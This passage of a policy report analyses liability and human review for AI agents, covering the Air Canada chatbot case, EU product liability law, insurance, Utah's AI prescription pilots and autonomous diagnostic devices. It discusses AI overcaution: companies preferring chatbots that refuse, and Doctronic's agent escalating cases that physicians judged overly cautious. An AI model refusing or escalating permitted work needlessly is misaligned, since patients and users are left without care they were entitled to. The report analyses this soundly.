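Moffatt's claim depended on Air Canada having been careless. Under negligence, a deployer that took reasonable care owes nothing even if its agent harms someone, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm however careful it was. Both rules give the deployer a reason to review, provided courts treat skipping a worthwhile review as careless. They differ in who bears the harm that remains after review, which in this example is 0.4 × 0.02 × $3,000 = $24 per decision. A careful deployer can ignore that $24 under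 negligence, because claimants bear it, but under strict liability it has to count the $24 as a business cost when deciding how much work to give the agent.

Suppose staff working alone cost $35 per decision, and an agent with review costs $15. Staff errors cause $3 of expected harm per decision in one office and $30 in another. The table shows the costs a deployer would compare, assuming that under a negligence rule a court would find neither the staff nor the reviewed agent careless.

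| Liability rule | Office with careful staff | Office with error-prone staff |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence for both | Staff $35, agent $15: uses the agent | Staff $35, agent $15: uses the agent |
| Strict for the agent only | Staff $35, agent $39: keeps staff | Staff $35, agent $39: keeps staff |
| Strict for both | Staff $38, agent $39: keeps staff | Staff $65, agent $39: uses the agent |

Only the last rule gives the cheaper result in both offices when everyone's losses are counted. Under the negligence rule, the first office automates work that its staff do better, and claimants suffer eight times as much harm.

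The middle row represents the opposite worry, that liability blocks tools safer than current practice. The second office keeps its error-prone staff because it would pay for the agent's mistakes but not for its staff's, so claimants lose $30 per decision instead of $24. In practice the gap in liability is narrower, since employers are already liable for employees' careless mistakes. Still, liability may lead a company to prefer a chatbot that refuses to answer. The company earns little or nothing when its chatbot sends someone to hospital in time, but it may pay heavily for a wrong answer and is rarely sued over a refusal.

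### What European law now covers

The European Union is extending strict liability to some of this harm. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for damage from a defect without proof of fault. Following a correction in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

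Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will probably be late. In autumn 2026 Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted two countries that had finished (Hungary and Croatia), 12 that had started and 13 with no significant progress. On 4 December Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland expected to meet the deadline but had published no draft law. Until a country writes the directive into its law, a person generally can't use it to sue a private company there.

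A company counts as a manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, or if it develops one for its own use. A clinic that only uses an agent it has bought is not a manufacturer, so its incentives still come mainly from negligence and contract law. To help claimants prove their case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

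But the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, the loss of non-professional data, and the losses that follow from them. It would not cover Moffatt's overpaid fare. Nor would it cover a wrongly stopped benefit, unless the recipient became ill as a result. The claimant must also show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and an agent that is wrong in 2% of cases may well meet that expectation, particularly if staff do worse. Claimants could then bear the remaining $24 of harm, as they do under negligence. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

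Chatbot advice is a difficult case because the directive covers software delivered as an online service but does not treat information as a product, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes. If a chatbot wrongly advises a patient to stop taking steroids, the manufacturer could argue that the software worked and only the information was bad. The directive does not apply in Britain, where the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 to bring software and AI under strict liability. The Commission does not expect to finish its report until late 2027.

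A companion AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules to return. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her objection to the amount of regulation is not evidence that liability has kept a safer tool off the market, and some developers of diagnostic AI accept liability for its results. Italy has meanwhile acted alone. Under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, people harmed by AI can obtain evidence, benefit from a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving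 AI Framework*.

### Losses that never reach the deployer

Moffatt took about 15 months, from the first application to the ruling, to recover C$650.88, and most people would give up sooner. If only one in 20 injured people files a claim, review saves the deployer $1.80 instead of $36. Collective actions can help by combining small claims, and all EU countries must now have a procedure for them, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

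Others never learn that they have a claim. Moffatt noticed the error because Air Canada refused the refund, and had a screenshot to prove it. If the chatbot had wrongly denied that reduced fares existed, Moffatt might have paid full price and never known. Under the directive, the three-year period for suing starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue still generally expires after ten years, which could be too soon for someone a faulty system left off a screening list.

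Public bodies are harder to sue. The tribunal that heard Moffatt's case cannot hear claims against the provincial or federal government, so it could not help someone misled by one of their chatbots. American law allows some negligence claims against the federal government but excludes those arising from misrepresentation, the kind of claim Moffatt made. When an agency does pay, the money comes from taxpayers, so the officials who chose the agent may hardly be affected.

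Some companies could not pay the full damages if they lost. The agent with a 2% chance of misreading a rule for all 10,000 files could do $30 million of harm at $3,000 a file, so the expected harm is $60 a file. A start-up with $2 million can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $4 a file, and the company would see a $10 review of each file as a waste of money.

Contracts can also move the loss onto users. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. The bank's terms from 27 October forbid such services from using customers' login details. More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, quotes Dimon as saying of customers who use them, "There's a liability transfer." Citi's terms make customers responsible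 for agents they authorise, and the retailer Target treats an agent's purchases as the customer's own, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

The banks have a point, because they neither built nor chose the agent. But customers usually can't inspect or fix it, so making them bear the loss does little to prevent the next error unless they can recover the money from the agent's developer. Terms that put the loss on customers don't automatically override American consumer law on unauthorised transfers. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

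### Insurers and the missing reviewer

Insurance could solve the start-up's problem, because a company that can't pay $30 million may be able to pay a premium. Its insurer also has a reason to test the agent before covering it. Some insurers already base AI cover on simulated tests, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million.

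General insurers, however, are preparing to exclude AI losses. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI by anyone. Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, is considering another for AI agents. How widely insurers will apply the exclusions won't be clear until policies come up for renewal. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called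 them a "backward step" and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

A rich deployer without insurance has more reason to review its agent's work, because it bears its own losses, but a poor one may leave its victims unpaid. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that an operator's errors-and-omissions policy generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, even if the policy has no AI exclusion. A careful deployer may therefore have no cover when its agent makes a mistake, because the deployer itself committed no wrongful act.

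Human review can also affect insurance cover. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI scribe that invents a crucial note from a consultation, after which a physician fatally misdiagnoses the patient. If the physician read the note and missed the error, this is ordinary malpractice and the professional liability policy should cover it. If the note fills in a prescription order that nobody reads, it is less clear that the policy applies. So a hospital could have a financial reason to keep a physician's signature even if the physician signs without reading.

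## AI prescriptions in Utah: doctors' review withdrawn in stages

Utah has allowed a company called Doctronic to renew prescriptions with an AI agent. Physicians check every renewal at first and fewer as evidence builds up. If the pilot runs its full course, they will eventually read only 5–10% of renewals, though every one will still carry a physician's name. This is a sensible approach because the cost rule can't be applied without an error rate, which nobody knows until someone has checked the agent's work. It is harder to say how many checked cases are enough.

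The permission comes from a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator suspends named rules for one firm, for a limited time and on conditions. The Utah Code allows the state to agree terms with a company that wants to use AI "despite a law or rule" that might otherwise prevent it. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the scheme, and the agency that regulates the field, in Doctronic's case the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. The three parties signed the 12-month *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025 (the word "draft" stayed in the title). The service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it in January 2026.

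### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, and her prescription has expired. She opens a free account with Doctronic, proves her identity through an outside service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and name, and checks that the name is hers. If this step fails, she gets an apology and an email address for technical support, so a blurred photo could leave her without medicine or a physician.

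If the name matches, the software queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of patients' prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends her case to a physician licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests she was due to have. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It should escalate if the information conflicts, her history is complicated, or there are signs that the medicine is harming her. She can also ask for a physician at any point. In every phase, the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

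The process relies heavily on the patient's answers. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have supplied, but it doesn't reliably show kidney tests or blood pressure readings. If a hospital told her last month to stop taking lisinopril and she misunderstood, the old prescription may still look active. Her own doctor might have noticed the mistake, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber to a renewal. Doctronic encourages patients to stay in touch with their doctors, and sends the renewal to Surescripts, where their doctors can look it up.

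### Are the drugs all low-risk?

The agent may only renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. Patients can have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician. The agreement's list of permitted drugs, or formulary, has 192 entries.

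Many entries are among the safest medicines, such as vitamin E, melatonin and the hay fever tablet cetirizine. But the list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause fatal bleeding. It includes glipizide, a diabetes drug that can lower blood sugar dangerously, and the steroid prednisone. The original version also included flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause a more dangerous one in some patients.

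For these drugs, both renewing a prescription and refusing to renew it can be dangerous. Renewing apixaban for someone with a bleeding ulcer could kill them, while leaving someone else without it could cause a stroke. A patient on long-term steroids is in similar danger if the tablets run out while an escalated case waits for a physician. "Renewing a prescription" is therefore too broad a category to show the stakes, and the distinction between approvals and refusals, on which Anthropic's exemption rests, doesn't help much either. An agent that is unsure can't assume that refusing is safe, and escalation is safe only if someone answers quickly.

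Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about several of these drugs. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide and adding checks for others. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would go to a physician. Patients on these three drugs would also see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year. Those on long-term prednisone would see one at day 60 and then every three months. The agent could not renew short, tapering courses of steroids.

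The state has since dropped two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, from the list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Butalbital is a sedative in some headache tablets and can cause dependence.

### The three phases

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the agent sends renewals directly and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, physicians audit 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases each quarter and review the whole system once a year.

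The signed agreement requires physicians to review "every AI-generated renewal decision" in phase two and introduces sampling only in phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) also says that in phase two a clinician must review a prescription soon after the agent issues it. Fierce Healthcare's article *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* contradicts the agreement, reporting that the company will check a 10% sample of cases in phase two, which would mean about 100 patients instead of 1,000.

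The agreement sets no deadline for the review, but how much it helps the patient depends on how soon it happens. A physician who finds a mistake the next morning can phone the patient before she has taken more than a tablet or two. A review done a month later mostly helps future patients.

The state has also changed how the pilot moves from phase one to phase two. Each group of medicines now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move. This fixes a weakness in the earlier rule. Only five of the original 192 entries were anticoagulants or antiplatelet drugs, so 250 patients might have included very few who took them. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the formulary, physicians will now check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all nine have reached phase two.

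However, 250 prescriptions can be weaker evidence than 250 patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. Renewing three blood pressure drugs for one man provides less evidence than renewing one each for three patients. Drugs in the same class can also differ in risk. Aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, so a run of safe aspirin renewals could count towards releasing apixaban from prior review.

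The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but it doesn't set a score the company must reach. The Office judges whether a result is good enough.

### What Utah waived

Without the agreement, Doctronic would risk breaking Utah's ban on practising a licensed profession without a licence whenever its agent authorised a renewal. The Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce that ban for renewals that follow the agreement. It also relaxes parts of the state's telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Finally, doctors who let their names go on prescriptions for people they have never assessed could normally face discipline for unprofessional conduct, but the Division won't pursue Doctronic's physicians merely for being the named prescriber.

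Patients keep every legal remedy they had before, and privacy and consumer disclosure laws still apply. The state can't waive federal law. Its Office says the pilots don't interfere with the authority of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over medical software, so Doctronic may also need the FDA's permission.

Doctronic's terms of service would have made the right to sue worth little. They included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The Office now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Self-insurance gives patients weaker protection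 if the company is small.

### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026, while the pilot was still in phase one. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. When it recommended renewal, the first physician agreed 91% of the time. If the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations right and the other 31% overly cautious.

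Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, calls the results very reasonable and welcomes overcaution in a new system. That seems right about the escalations, which delay patients somewhat. But the 97% figure makes the renewals look better than they were. Of every 100 renewals the agent recommended, the first physician questioned nine, and the second sided with the agent on about six of those. No second physician reviewed the other 91, so the second review could only raise the score. If the second physicians had reviewed all 100 and been as strict as the first, they would also have questioned nine. Three of those would be the ones both physicians rejected, and about six would come from the 91 the first had approved, leaving about 85 that both approved.

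The 91% figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of prior review. It means a physician would have held up about one in eleven recommended renewals. Most of those delays may have prevented very little harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the state had not been told of any serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team attacked the system and found vulnerabilities, but the Office thought they were unlikely to affect ordinary users.

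The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which gains if the pilot advances. They also judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might approve the renewal for the same reason the agent did, and the case would count as agreement. Only someone who had the patient's full record or interviewed the patient again could find that kind of error.

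Fierce Healthcare reported, alongside the company's figures, that the Office has started an independent review of the data. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the licensing board, also lists a third-party evaluation as under way. Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. Its agreement ran until October 2026, and the Office says any extension requires a decision.

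### What 250 safe patients can show

Suppose 250 patients go through the pilot and none comes to serious harm. The true risk is still not zero. If each renewal has a chance r of causing a serious event, the chance of seeing none in n renewals is

(1 − r)ⁿ

To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5% and solve for r. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is about −r, so

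r ≈ 3 / n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, no serious events in 250 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, and none in 1,250 with a rate of up to about 0.24%. If the agent then handled 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 0.24% would mean 240 serious events a year. The real rate could be far lower, but 1,250 patients without a serious event would not prove it.

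Even 0.24% is a little too low, because the first 250 patients had a physician as well as the agent, so their results show how safe the two are together. The agent first acts alone in phase two, where 1,000 patients without a serious event would give a limit of 0.3%. The rule also works only if someone notices every serious event. A physician who reviews a decision a few days later can see whether it followed the guidelines, but can't see a bleed that happens in the tenth week of a 90-day supply. To count such events, Doctronic would have to follow up its patients or rely on complaints.

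Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on the drug. Suppose a major bleed does harm worth $100,000, a physician would catch 60% of the errors that lead to one, and each review costs $10. By the earlier cost rule, prior review is worth paying for if the rate of such errors is above

10 / (0.6 × 100,000) = 1 in 6,000

Showing that the rate is lower than that would take about 18,000 renewals without an event, more than 14 times the number in both review phases combined. So the first two phases can reveal a badly flawed agent, but they can't show that it can safely renew anticoagulants without a doctor's review. They are better suited to measuring how often common, visible problems occur, such as missed drug interactions.

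### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that each refill requires a clinical assessment to adjust doses and catch side effects or new drug interactions, and that patients who go without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live.

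The state refused the next day. It said that physicians were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care, and that the Office could change or cancel it if safety benchmarks were not met. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited members to help review the results. Pavelle told Axios (*Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026) that Doctronic was following the process as designed, with continued physician involvement. The state's answer is adequate for phase one, but the board was objecting to a programme meant to let the agent renew prescriptions without that review.

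The board's argument also has a weakness, because ordinary renewals often involve much less assessment than its letter describes. The Office notes in its May memorandum that in many clinics a covering doctor approves requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last supplied. However, the Office acknowledges that precise national data on how thoroughly clinics review renewals are limited. Without knowing how often ordinary renewals go wrong, neither side can show that the agent does better or worse than current practice.

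Critics had also asked why Doctronic could renew prescriptions without the patient's health record. The memorandum discusses three options, which are requiring access to the record (or a free video appointment instead), encouraging access, and changing nothing. It adopts the second, and Doctronic asks patients who decline why they did so. A strict requirement could exclude people whose records are hard to obtain, and by one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

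The case for access is reasonable, but the memorandum's safety argument is inconsistent. It says records would add only modest protection because the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it later asks for current laboratory results before the agent releases apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also says a patient's history is most informative in long-term illness, which the pilot targets. A better policy might require records for these four drugs and only encourage them for cetirizine.

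The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, but the pilot can prevent only the deaths that result from difficulty getting a renewal. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, and even that includes people who can't afford the medicine. At three months the Office had favourable anecdotes, such as accounts of round-the-clock service in several languages, but no robust evidence of benefit.

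Other doctors have asked for more evidence and tighter safeguards. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful. It also points to limited evidence before the launch, unresolved questions of accountability and the need for independent evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The main study in Doctronic's proposal compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits, and their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Pavelle was one of the study's authors. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the licensing board to press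 for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

### First-time prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system write new prescriptions. Nolla Health's system treats mild to moderate acne in adults. Patients photograph their faces and fill in a medical history, and the system scores the acne, chooses a treatment and issues the prescription. It can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

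Nolla's task is mostly safer than Doctronic's because mistakes are likely to do less harm, although choosing a treatment for a new patient takes more judgement than continuing an existing one. The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which usually clear up when the patient stops using the cream. If an error does $100 of harm and the other figures stay the same, prior review is worth its cost only when more than about 17% of prescriptions involve such an error. Treating about 18 patients without such an error would be enough to show that the rate is lower than that, compared with 18,000 for the anticoagulants.

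Nolla's review is also stricter in some ways. Two physicians independently check every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them weekly. After that, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Before the system can issue prescriptions without prior review, its decisions must match the physicians' in at least 95% of cases, and it must not miss any "hard stop", a fixed rule that blocks a prescription, for example if the patient is pregnant or under 18. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing every prescription before it goes out.

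The table compares these terms with those for Doctronic and for Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medicines in another Utah pilot.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals | Psychiatric renewals | New acne prescriptions |
| Prior review | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| After-the-fact review of every case | 1,000 patients | 1,000 cases | 400 patients |
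| Sampled audit | 5–10% a month | Continuing samples, plus audits after incidents | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to leave prior review | No figure in the agreement | More than 98% | At least 95% |

Doctronic's 91% agreement with the first physician would miss both Nolla's and Legion's targets, while its 97% figure would meet only Nolla's. A pass mark therefore means little unless the written agreement also specifies whose opinion counts and what happens when two physicians disagree.

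A score from 100 patients is also fairly rough. A system that agrees with physicians only 90% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% on its first 100 cases. The test of hard stops is weaker, because only patients who should trigger one count towards it. If ten of the first 100 patients should be blocked and the system blocks all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of such cases. Hard stops are fixed rules, so engineers can also test them on thousands of invented patients without putting anyone at risk. But those tests can't show how often real patients give wrong answers, as a woman might if she doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

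The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before winning approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, so the company doesn't have sole control over the people who judge its work. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, still objects to AI practising medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards expected of human doctors.

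Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time. August AI will renew medicines for long-term conditions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will screen women for pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth, and guide them through exercises. Both companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight. The Office has also asked the licensing board to help it assess about 40 more proposals. The Office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is close to this report's definition of stakes.

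Nolla also hopes to expand. Its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he would like to treat patients from the age of 13, and that the company is exploring birth control. Some contraceptive pills raise the risk of blood clots, especially in women who smoke or have certain kinds of migraine. A clean record with 500 acne patients would be almost no evidence of how well the system recognises those women, so birth control would need its own, much longer period of prior review.

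## Diagnosis without a clinician: eye disease, skin cancer and mammograms

Doctronic started work in Utah under an agreement that set no pass mark. Medical device regulators, by contrast, can require a developer to define one narrow task, commit to a level of accuracy and test the finished system before selling it. If the system passes, the regulator may let it give results that no clinician checks. The FDA first gave this permission in 2018, to a system for diabetic eye disease.

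### A pass mark for one eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment works best, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. The IDx-DR software, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary doctor's office test for retinopathy. A staff member photographs both retinas, and the software checks that the pictures are good enough. It then gives one of two results (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the result is a referral to an eye care professional. Otherwise, the result is negative, with instructions to repeat the screening in 12 months.

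Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx's system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same eyes, and three trained readers at a specialist centre graded them. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it until the end, so the version that passed was the one IDx had submitted.

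The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the published targets of 85% and 82.5%. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, because it required only evidence that the true figures were above 75% and 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, which is strong evidence that true sensitivity is above 75%, but it could still be below 85%.

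The table shows the 819 people with a usable result from both the system and the readers. (The headline percentages come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from these counts.)

| Result | Had the disease | No disease, or mild | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 | An eye specialist examines the patient |
| Negative | 25 | 556 | The patient waits 12 months for another test |

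The FDA received the application in January 2018 and authorised the system that April, creating a new device category for it in the middle of the agency's three risk classes. This amount of testing is not typical. According to Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, many AI devices reach the American market by routes that don't require a forward-looking clinical study, and most recalls involve products with no clinical validation.

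### Why a missed case costs more

A false positive sends the patient to a specialist, who in effect reviews the result by looking at the eye before treating anything. After a negative result, nobody looks at the eye again for a year, so the machine acts without review only when it reports that little or nothing is wrong. In the trial, 25 of the 581 negative results (4.3%) were wrong. The share should be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. A patient who receives a wrong negative has no reason to contest it, and may first learn of the error when her sight gets worse.

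Most of the cases the system missed were less advanced. It identified 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including everyone with the most severe form. It did worse on cases where a more detailed scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina, catching 16 of 19.

The result also doesn't cover every eye disease, which a patient may not realize. The system gave a negative result to six of the 11 people in the trial with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of the 26 with signs that can precede macular degeneration. It wasn't designed to look for either condition, but an ophthalmologist examining the same eyes might have noticed these signs.

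Accuracy also depends on what counts as disease. A review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, describes a Dutch study in which the system's sensitivity was 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another. For sight-threatening disease it was about 62–64%, far below the figure in the American trial. A pass mark therefore has to specify the grading scale and the patients as well as the percentage.

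The argument for using the system anyway is that many people currently go unexamined. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases with the usual hand-held examination. If half of patients attend an examination and the ophthalmologist catches 73% of cases, about 37 of every 100 people with the disease learn that they have it. If their family doctor's office tests all 100, about 87 get a positive result. If only half of those 87 then see a specialist, about 44 get there, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one than you would expect from the accuracy figures.

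### The developer accepts liability

American malpractice law can hold doctors responsible both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice, which Aránguiz Dias and colleagues call a "double bind". The problem is worse with LumineticsCore, since most family doctors aren't comfortable judging a retina themselves. Its manufacturer has taken on liability by contract in place of the clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional.

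The American Medical Association wants this to be the norm. Its position since 2019 has been that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it, for example by carrying medical liability insurance. The argument is sound, even though the association represents doctors, who would otherwise pay. Only the developer can improve the software, and having to pay for missed cases gives it a reason to do so. The clinic remains responsible for its own mistakes, such as failing to tell a patient about a positive result.

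The arrangement may be hard to copy because it depends on a measured error rate for one task, which lets the developer estimate the risk it is accepting and lets an insurer price it. A company whose chatbot answers any medical question has no such error rate.

### DERM: clearing patients who may have cancer

Mistakes are more dangerous in skin cancer than in eye disease, because a missed melanoma can kill. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses moles and other skin lesions after a general practitioner has made an urgent referral for suspected cancer. A trained staff member photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM labels it benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. If DERM suspects cancer or a pre-cancerous condition, a dermatologist reviews the case. Like the eye test, DERM acts without human review only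 when the result is reassuring.

In February 2025 DERM received a Class III mark under European device rules, which allows it to clear patients without a doctor's check. Class III devices face the strictest scrutiny, and the diabetic eye system holds only a Class IIa mark, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. Skin Analytics claims in its announcement, *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, that DERM is 99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer, against 98.9% for dermatologists. If this means the share of benign results that are correct, it is less impressive than it looks, because only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer and a system that cleared patients at random would be right about 94% of the time.

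Sensitivity is a better guide. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, reviewed the evidence in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). In the company's NHS data, DERM's sensitivity was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. In one study, DERM caught 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from images caught 97%. In another, DERM caught 96% and dermatologists seeing patients in person caught 93.8%. Neither study tested whether the two were equivalent, and the first study's results are compatible with a true sensitivity for DERM as low as 84.7%. NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but this is weaker than evidence that DERM doesn't miss more.

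NICE's committee had first recommended only more research. In May 2025 it allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects evidence and hospitals monitor its accuracy, as they are required to do. The committee also wanted a health professional to review the results of patients with black or brown skin. DERM had missed no cancers among such patients, but there were few of them. By the rule of three, no misses in 30 cancers would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%.

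### Is a second reader worth it?

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases from the urgent pathway. That fits NICE's figures. About a quarter of lesions are ineligible, for example because they are under hair, on the palms or soles, or near a nail. The company assumes in its economic model that DERM clears 42% of the remaining lesions that aren't cancer.

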